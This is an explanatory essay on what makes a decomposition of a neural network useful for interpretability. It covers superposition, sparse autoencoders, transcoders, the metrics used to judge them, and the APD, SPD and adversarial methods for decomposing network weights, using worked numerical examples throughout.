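# What makes a decomposition of a neural network useful for understanding it, beyond being accurate

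## How an exact description of a network can fail to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the calculation and the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but they don't choose the numbers themselves, and reading through them reveals very little about how the network works. Researchers therefore try to break the network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, which Anthropic (2023) described as the first step of the field's programme.

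A decomposition expresses a network's internal activity or weights as a combination of parts that people can study separately. Any network has infinitely many decompositions, and many of them are exact. Researchers disagree about what a decomposition needs besides exactness to help people understand the network, and new work on weights and individual neurons reopened the debate in 2026.

### What there is to decompose

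A neural network passes a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence, through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 and a constant of zero outputs 0 for the inputs 3 and 1, because the sum is −0.5. For the inputs 3 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5, and so is the output. The numbers computed in the layers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

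Training starts with random weights and computes the loss, which measures how far off the network's predictions are. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

Most of the networks in this debate are language models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

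h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it. Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each token separately. One set of weights leads from the stream into the neurons, and another leads from the neurons back into the stream. So at any depth, the stream equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers have added so far.

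Researchers can study such a network purely from outside, by looking at which inputs produce which outputs. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural interpretability and note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Mechanistic interpretability uses the activations and weights to study the steps between input and output.

Researchers can decompose either a network's activations or its weights. With activations, they write the list of activations h on a given input as a sum of fixed directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. Ideally, each direction φ stands for one feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", and each α gives the strength of that feature on that input. With weights, they write the network's whole set of weights θ as a sum of simpler sets, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …, each of which ideally carries out one small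 piece of the calculation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of the fact that the sky is blue. A network may spread this knowledge over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single P could hold it. Setting that P to zero should then make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky.

The choice between decomposing activations and decomposing weights matters because activations are intermediate results that the weights produce. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) grant that work on activations has taught researchers much about what networks represent. They object that it replaces the network's own operations with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to trace the explanation back to the weights.

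### Why accuracy is too weak a test

The obvious way to check a decomposition is to recombine its parts and compare the result with the original network. A complete listing of every neuron's arithmetic passes this check perfectly, but Braun and colleagues objected in 2025 that such a listing is needlessly long and that its parts have mixed meanings. Even for the four-layer language model in the 2026 paper, which is tiny by current standards, the listing would include 67 million weights. Treating the whole network as a single part would also pass the check, as Braun and colleagues point out.

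Between these extremes lie descriptions with a sensible number of parts that are exact and still misleading. Two numbers are enough to build one. Suppose a layer of an image model holds two independent features: a is 1 if the picture contains a cat and 0 if it does not, and b does the same for a car. Now describe the layer with two other numbers:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

On a graph with axes a and b, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The change loses no information, because a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 recover the original numbers. The table gives both descriptions for each kind of picture. Its last column gives the values of a and b recovered after deleting v (setting it to zero).

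| Picture | a, b | u, v | a, b after deleting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cat only | 1, 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Car only | 0, 1 | 0.707, −0.707 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.414, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most people would say that a and b are the real features here. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write about a nearly identical example, in which cat and car seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. It is surprisingly hard to say why. If a feature is any function of the input, u is as much a feature as a. If a feature has to be something that people understand, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not yet discovered, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a third definition, that a feature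 is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

We can't choose between the two descriptions by looking at the network's outputs either. If an engineer stored u and v in the residual stream in place of a and b, and adjusted the next weights to undo the change, the model would behave identically on every input. In a real network, nobody knows a and b beforehand, so researchers have looked for tests that don't require knowing them, and three are common.

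A description is sparse if it uses few parts on any one input. The usual measure, L0, counts the nonzero parts. A picture of a cat alone uses one part in the first description and two in the second. Braun and colleagues (2025) justify preferring few parts by the principle that the shortest description of some data is the best one. In the example, a and b are usually sparser, but a picture with both a cat and a car needs two parts in the first description and only u in the second. If cats and cars each appear in a tenth of the pictures, independently of each other, a and b average 0.2 active parts per picture, and u and v average 0.37. If each appears in more than two thirds of the pictures, the mixtures u and v are sparser. Sparsity therefore favours the right parts on the assumption that features are rare, which is as much an assumption about the data as about the network.

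A method is stable to the extent that it finds the same parts when researchers rerun it from another random starting point, on another sample of data, or with room for a different number of parts. Turning the axes by 20 or 65 degrees gives a description as exact as turning them by 45 degrees, so a method that checks only accuracy would return u and v only by luck. If the method must also use a single part whenever a single feature is present, only the original axes qualify (apart from changes in their order and signs), and every successful run finds a and b. Repeatability proves little without a requirement like this, because a program that always turns the axes by 45 degrees would return u and v every time.

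Ablation means removing a part, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. A decomposition has local ablatability if the parts it marks as unimportant on a given input can be removed on that input without changing the output. On the cat picture, b is already zero, so deleting it does nothing. Deleting v instead leaves u at 0.707, which translates back to a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so half of the cat signal is lost and an equal car signal appears. Deleting v on the car picture gives the same two values, so no later layer could tell the two pictures apart. Both u and v are needed on both pictures. A decomposition into u and v could still pass the test by marking both as important on every input, because there would then be nothing to remove. The test is therefore useful only if the decomposition must also keep the number of important parts small. Researchers differ over how severe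 the removals should be, and the strictest versions require that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination.

The same problem occurs with weights. Suppose the next layer computes 2a + 3b, with weights (2, 3). One exact way to split them is (2, 0) + (0, 3). On the cat picture, the output is 2 with or without the second piece. Another exact split is (2.5, 2.5) + (−0.5, 0.5). On the cat picture, the two pieces give the correct output, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, but removing the second piece raises it to 2.5. The full layer would compute the same value from half a cat and half a car, because this split applies the same 45-degree turn to the weights.

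All three tests presuppose that the network has separable parts. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper. They assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and they say that a network without this modularity could not be split into separate working units.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The choice of axes matters when a layer is followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which acts on each number separately. If ReLU follows the layer in the example, a and b pass through unchanged, since neither is ever negative. But v is −0.707 on the car picture, so ReLU sets it to zero, and the result is again half a cat and half a car. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture gives some directions a special status, and they reserve the word "neuron" for those directions. MLP blocks have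 such directions inside them, unlike the residual stream, so their neurons are the natural first candidates for the parts of a decomposition.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects what the model does about each of those things. If the network in the example kept u in a neuron, that neuron's activation would be 0.707 for either a cat alone or a car alone, so a researcher who looked only at u could not tell which was in the picture.

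The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

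Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along either neighbouring direction gives a false reading of about 0.31, and measuring along the two far directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant added beforehand can remove the weak positive ones. If many features are present at once, their false readings add up and the scheme breaks down, which is why the network used it only when features were rare. Larger layers can fit far more features this way. With n numbers, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

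Evidence from full-sized networks supports one part of this account, that features add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two came close to the activations for the third. This held across ten such examples, but not for the raw pixels. Adding is necessary for superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues but does not establish it, since features could also add in a network with a separate neuron for each one.

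If superposition is common, a decomposition will often need more parts than the layer has neurons. In the cat and car example, someone who started from u and v could recover the two features by rotating the axes back. When two numbers hold five features, no rotation is enough, because there are only two axes. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gave researchers some hope of finding the features, since a long list can often be recovered from a shorter one if most of its entries are zero. Researchers began to learn large sets of directions from recorded activations, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained for the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further observations that led researchers toward this approach: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and the recall of a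 single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can occur without it. In the example, two neurons are enough for two features, yet a network that stored u and v would have two polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result to the same effect. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its original evidence.

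These doubts contribute to five competing views about which decomposition to prefer. Defenders of learned sparse features hold that a large dictionary of directions, with few active at a time, comes closest to the concepts a network uses. Researchers who decompose weights, including Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, want parts of the network's own machinery that can be removed wherever an input does not need them. Cammarata and others would return to neurons, encouraged by the finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoders supply. A fourth group would train networks to be sparse from the start, so that there is less to untangle afterwards. A fifth would judge a decomposition by what people can do with it. Lindsey (2026) takes a similar attitude in *Interpretability team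 priorities update*, which reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, after long trying to decompose models completely, now gives more of its effort to work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

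## The case for learned sparse features

When a layer has more features than axes, a list with more directions than axes may still recover them, provided that few of the directions are in use at a time. Researchers call such a list a dictionary and each entry a latent.

The pentagon of five features in Elhage and colleagues' small network shows how this could work. Suppose the dictionary holds those five feature directions and only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8. The reading along the first direction is 0.8, and the false readings along the other four are lower. Keeping the largest reading and setting the others to zero leaves a single nonzero entry, which identifies the right feature at the right strength. Multiplying the first direction by 0.8 rebuilds the activation exactly.

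Recovery can fail when two features occur together. If the first and third features are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the second direction, which is the same activation the second feature would produce alone at strength 0.62. The activation's two numbers are therefore not enough to tell which features were present. A method designed to use few active features will attribute the activation to the second feature, which is more likely to be correct if features seldom occur together. Such confusions should be less common in large layers, where directions can overlap less.

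Some theory supports this hope. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one way of training sparse autoencoders recovers every feature under a particular statistical model, even when features outnumber dimensions. But a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that researchers must check such guarantees separately for each method and each pattern of features. It adds that a dictionary of this kind assumes each feature is a single direction with a strength, and a curved feature may not fit that format.

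### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the network's activation and z lists how active each latent is. The encoder weights W_enc take a reading for each latent, and the two b's are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

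‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

This penalty also weakens the latents that remain. If one latent has to represent a feature of strength 1 along a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own threshold and sets the latent to zero below it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents, that grows with the square of L0's distance from a target.

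In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several older, stronger algorithms for learning dictionaries, but chose the autoencoder partly because it is weaker. Finding the exact sparsest solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so the network is very unlikely to be doing it. A powerful algorithm might therefore extract features that the network cannot read. An autoencoder's encoder does roughly what an MLP layer does (multiply, add, apply a ReLU), so it should separate features about as well as the network does.

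### What the first dictionaries found

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded activations and closely examined one with 4,096 latents. One latent in that dictionary responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

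No neuron tracked Arabic script as the latent did. When the researchers looked at the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, only one neuron had any Arabic in its set, and only in a single text. The neuron whose activity was closest to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would probably never have noticed that the model represented Arabic script.

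The latent might still have reflected a pattern in the text that the network did not use. But the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so the researchers could use that effect as an independent check. Removing the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, and artificially raising it made Arabic characters more likely. This is good evidence that the network used the latent's direction. We can infer little from it about the typical latent, because Bricken and colleagues chose examples that a simple program could recognise from the characters alone.

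They also set out three conditions for a useful decomposition. People should be able to describe when each latent is active, the latent's effects on later calculations should fit that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does. The Arabic latent meets the first two conditions fairly well. The third, which applies to the whole dictionary, has been the hardest to meet.

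Larger models needed larger dictionaries. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from a late layer of GPT-4. At this size, latents often "die", meaning they stop responding to any input. Up to 90% died without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the 16-million-latent autoencoder. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one latent into several narrower ones, so having more latents does not necessarily mean that researchers have found more distinct features.

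### Transcoders and the steps between features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. The obvious next step is to work out how latents before an MLP affect latents after it. This is difficult because a latent usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and their combined effect changes with the input.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the limits of experiments on a single text with a latent for Polish surnames. Suppose that this latent helps to activate a later latent on one text. Experiments on that text can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether there are other texts where the Polish surname would not.

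A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, by minimising

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The result is a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP. If an earlier latent i writes along direction dᵢ and a later latent j reads along direction eⱼ, then i contributes zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) to j at the same token. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product dᵢ · eⱼ comes from the weights alone, so it describes a connection that holds for every text. Connections that pass through attention need an extra term, and Dunefsky and colleagues don't try to explain how the attention patterns arise.

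They tested whether these connections were informative by trying to work out what a latent in GPT-2 small responds to without reading any text that activates it. One latent's input came from semicolons at the current token and from years, surnames and an opening bracket earlier in the text. They guessed that it marked semicolons inside bracketed citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this. In a separate blind test on a larger model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. The difference is small, but it suggests that the transcoders' simpler connections don't make their latents harder to interpret. Interpretable latents are limited evidence on their own, because autoencoders can also produce them from networks with random weights.

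Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The rebuilt output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum of contributions from all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = W(1→ℓ) a₁ + W(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a₁ lists the latent activations at the first layer, and W(1→ℓ) carries them to layer ℓ. A single latent can now do what a chain of similar latents would otherwise do in successive layers, which makes the resulting circuits shorter.

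One of their examples uses a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the model had to complete after "(N". The circuit runs from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's initial, and then to a latent that promotes "DAG". The circuit shows much less about the role of "National", perhaps because that word mainly influences attention, which the method doesn't explain. A list of neuron values would contain the same calculation, but it would be harder to read.

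Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they replaced every MLP with the largest transcoder, and the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, on which it was at least 80% confident. When they study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back as separate, unexplained items so that the outputs match exactly. However, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* warns that a transcoder can match the network's outputs through different steps.

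These methods are now fairly standard. Google DeepMind (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million latents, and training targets 10 to 150 active at once. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of them to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, so that latents with little effect on the output would count for less. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt the circuit-tracing method for open models. Anthropic used both autoencoder latents and circuit graphs when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

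Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, puts the compute for training the dictionaries in Google's first Gemma Scope release at more than $200,000, and thinks that thousands or even millions of small detectors for chosen concepts would often cost less. The usual reply is that someone has to choose those concepts first, whereas a dictionary can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. Potts is unconvinced, because a dictionary has a fixed size and nobody has shown that it reliably captures the most important concepts. The Arabic example suggests that unsupervised discovery works to some extent, but it can't show how much a dictionary leaves out.

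### Sparsity as a short description

The number of active latents roughly measures the length of a description. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, which take 12,288 bits to write out at 16 bits each. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents can rebuild the activation with 32 of them, naming each latent takes 15 bits and recording its strength takes another 16. The whole description then takes 992 bits, about a twelfth of the original. The dictionary is long, but it only has to be written down once for all texts.

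Counting active latents ignores the bits needed to identify which ones are active, and that number grows with the dictionary. Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, both point out that this permits an absurd solution. An infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for each possible activation could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active latent, but it would explain nothing. It would also save no bits, because identifying the right latent would take as many as writing out the activation.

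Bricken and colleagues tried scoring dictionaries by total description length early on, but gave it up. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents and small errors could have shorter total descriptions than sparser ones with larger errors, and the score did not generally match the researchers' judgment of which latents made sense. Description length is still a good reason to want sparsity, but the field has not turned it into a working measure.

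Most researchers instead train several autoencoders at different levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction error against L0. Allowing more active latents lowers the error, so the points form a curve, and a method with a lower curve is supposed to be better. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade-off for GPT-4. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 36% of the variation in the activations for a dictionary of one million latents, and about 30% for 16 million. The error never falls below about 20% at this sparsity, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder may be noise or structure that sparse directions do not capture.

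A worse dictionary can also have a better sparsity-reconstruction curve. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* demonstrates this with artificial data built from 50 known features, about 11 of them present at a time. With 11 active latents, a trained autoencoder recovered all 50 features. With only one active latent, it learned latents almost unrelated to the real features but reconstructed the data better than an autoencoder given the correct dictionary.

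In the cat and car example, if cats and cars often appear together and the dictionary may use only one latent, the mixture u rebuilds a picture of both exactly, while a latent for cats alone leaves out the car. The lower error comes from learning which features tend to occur together. So the curve is a fair comparison only when L0 is close to the number of features present, which is unknown for a language model. This is a reason not to make dictionaries as sparse as possible, but it doesn't refute the case for sparse features, which the run with 11 active latents even supports.

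### How much of the network a dictionary captures

An error of 30% in an activation could be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether later layers need what is missing. Researchers therefore put the rebuilt activation back into the network, let it finish its calculation, and see how much its loss rises. To turn the rise into a percentage, many of them compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

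loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original)

A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that does no better than deletion scores zero. But deletion is an extremely weak baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far about the text, so L_deleted is huge and even a poor reconstruction scores well. Dunefsky and colleagues used a milder baseline for MLPs, replacing the output with its average over many texts. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses deletion.

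Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a new model to the loss the original has with the autoencoder in place. Dividing this by the compute used to train the original gives the fraction of pretraining compute recovered. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder, applied at a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the deletion measure but only about 10% of the pretraining compute.

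They can differ so much because loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows. A common approximation is L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, E is the floor that loss can't go below, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes a fixed share of the loss above the floor. If that share is 30%, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.6 for a model that is 2 above the floor, but by only 0.15 for a model that is 0.5 above it. A rise of 0.15 therefore cancels out a much larger fraction of the stronger model's training compute.

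The table applies the same rise of 0.2 to three invented models, assuming a floor of 1.5 and a loss of 12 after deletion.

| Original loss | Loss with autoencoder | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.7 | 97.6% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 97.9% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 98.0% | 11% |

As the models improve, the first score rises slightly while the second falls sharply. The first alone would suggest that autoencoders work slightly better on stronger models. These figures are also for only one layer. Tracing a circuit through a whole network means replacing many layers, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the errors can compound. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that the dictionary misses part of the model's behaviour, and says that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

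Defenders reply that reconstruction is only one measure of quality. A dictionary can miss a lot and still contain the latent that someone needs. The 10% compute figure also doesn't mean that the dictionary captures only 10% of the features, because small errors across many features could raise the loss as much as missing some entirely. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the figure, proposed several other tests alongside it.

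One test used 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and measured how well the best single latent could do each one. Another removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's possible next tokens. In GPT-2 small, removing a latent had an effect equivalent to changing the predictions for 10 to 14% of those tokens, compared with about 60% for removing one of the stream's own numbers. A further test checked whether a simple explanation fits all the cases in which a latent is active and no others. An earlier automated score was less strict. For a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", it gave a high rating to the explanation "the word stop", which covers every case but is far too broad.

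Larger dictionaries generally did better on all of these tests, which gives some support to the view that the remaining problems are mostly a matter of scale. The best number of active latents, however, differed even among the defenders' own tests. Up to a point, allowing more active latents improved the results on the 61 tasks and narrowed the effects of removal, but it made the latents harder to explain with simple patterns of words.

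The importance of the missing compute depends on the dictionary's purpose. Someone looking for a particular feature can check the latent directly, as Bricken and colleagues did with Arabic, and needn't care much about what the dictionary misses, although simpler methods have beaten autoencoders at some practical tasks. Ruling out a dangerous capability is harder. The last tenfold increase in training compute separates a model from its less capable predecessors, so the abilities that most need explaining may well be in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

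## The case for splitting the weights into removable parts

A larger dictionary may reduce a transcoder's error, but the transcoder still performs a different calculation from the layer it replaces. It usually has many more hidden units and often a different nonlinearity. Braun and colleagues argue that such a replacement can perform calculations that the original layer could not. To choose a replacement that computes in the same way as the network, researchers would already have to know how the network computes, which is what they are trying to find out.

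The mismatch also causes practical problems. Suppose a circuit of transcoder latents explains how a model completes an acronym. An engineer who wants to change that behaviour has to change the model's weights, and the latents don't show which ones. The engineer would also struggle to predict from the circuit how the model will behave on texts unlike those used to train the transcoder.

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into pieces, so it doesn't need to replace any part of the network. Any subset of the pieces adds up to a set of weights that the original architecture can run. The method also treats attention and MLPs the same way, whereas the transcoders in circuit tracing don't explain attention patterns.

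### Describing the machinery instead of the activations

The approach dates from January 2025, when Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ. The full list does everything the network does, and a list of zeros does nothing. A mechanism, such as the storage of one fact, should be a list somewhere in between. They look for components that meet three conditions:

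- Faithfulness: the components add up to θ.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component spans few layers, and few independent directions within each layer.

Together these conditions require a short description of the machinery that the network uses on each input. A sparse autoencoder is also trained to give a short description, but of the activations. Suppose a layer only rotates its input. A transcoder can describe that layer with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs, so that fewer are active at a time. Braun and colleagues argue that the number of weight components cannot grow in this way, because the components have to add up to the original matrix.

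They also propose defining a feature as a property of the input that brings a particular mechanism into use. Elhage and colleagues had found it hard to say why "cat" is a feature and "cat plus car" is not. Under the new definition, "cat plus car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism devoted to it. The difficulty is now in defining "mechanism", but researchers can at least test a proposed mechanism by removing it from the weights.

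The same idea might explain why some dictionary directions resemble one another. In one sparse autoencoder, a latent for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, German topics and famous people, though the dictionary lists them as separate entries. Braun and colleagues suspect that the directions are similar because the network applies the same physics-related weights to everything related to physics. This is still a conjecture, since APD was practical only for toy networks.

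### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Every APD component has a value for each weight in the network, and training adjusts these values. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network with the sum as its weights. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original network's output, while other penalties keep the components simple and their total close to the original weights θ.

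Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they could identify beforehand. One was the pentagon network, which stores five features in two numbers. Its weight matrix has one column per feature. When only one feature is present, the network multiplies the other four columns by zero, so the natural mechanisms are five matrices, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere. APD found these five. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces, could have produced at most two pieces, because the matrix has only two rows.

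In another test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD found a separate component for each of these 100 functions, which a list of neurons could not have separated because the functions shared neurons.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which researchers have to choose without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. And gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing. The paper's method, SPD, makes two changes to APD that address all three.

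The first change was to split each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix has the form UVᵀ. It reads the activation x along one direction, V, to get the number V·x, and writes that number along another direction, U. A full matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one matrix of the same size can be described with only 3,840 (3,072 for U and 768 for V). There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still find five mechanisms in the pentagon network.

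The second change was to replace the gradient estimates with a learned causal importance, g. For each subcomponent and input, a small additional network predicts a value of g between 0 and 1. At 1, the subcomponent has to stay fully in place, and at 0, removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. A penalty on g removes the need to choose k, so the number of subcomponents in use can vary between inputs.

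SPD recovered the lengths in the pentagon network to within about 1%. It also worked on two networks where APD had failed or had great difficulty. One was the pentagon network with an extra layer that passes the two stored numbers on unchanged. SPD used two subcomponents for that layer, the fewest that can make up its matrix, and left the others close to zero.

SPD also contradicted an earlier APD result. APD had split the output weights of the 50-neuron network into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function, but SPD found a single block of 50 subcomponents that the network uses together. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD had been wrong, probably because k was badly chosen. They had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so even toy networks with supposedly known mechanisms are a less certain check than they seem.

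Christensen and Smith (2025) then adapted SPD to transformers. They trained a toy transformer to continue repeated patterns (if B followed A earlier in the text, it should predict B after the next A) and recovered the two-step circuit they expected. They also decomposed part of GPT-2 small, a real language model, and found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball.

### How adversarial decomposition works

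In May 2026, Braun and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated to VPD because APD was already in use. It keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances. Its main additions are a harsher removal test and a penalty on subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms.

The method starts by writing each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition, which would be worthless if Δ did much of the work. VPD therefore fixes the causal importance of Δ at zero, so that the output should survive its removal, and also penalises its size.

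A second network then predicts g for every subcomponent at every token. In SPD, this prediction depended only on how strongly the subcomponent itself responded. VPD uses a transformer that receives activations from all layers and tokens. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model that Braun and colleagues used it to study. Nobody understands this larger network, but it only predicts which subcomponents are unimportant, and researchers can check its predictions by removing those subcomponents.

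A subcomponent can respond to an input without being important for it. In the pentagon network, a subcomponent for one feature responds weakly to a neighbouring feature, but the next ReLU can remove this false reading. Removing the subcomponent then makes no difference, so its g should be 0. A transcoder has to use its latents' thresholds to filter out these false readings, while VPD leaves them in place and marks them as unimportant.

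The next step multiplies each subcomponent by a number called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

The mask is always 1 if g is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if g is 0. If g is 0.6 and r is 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.8. Ideally, the model's output stays the same for every value of r.

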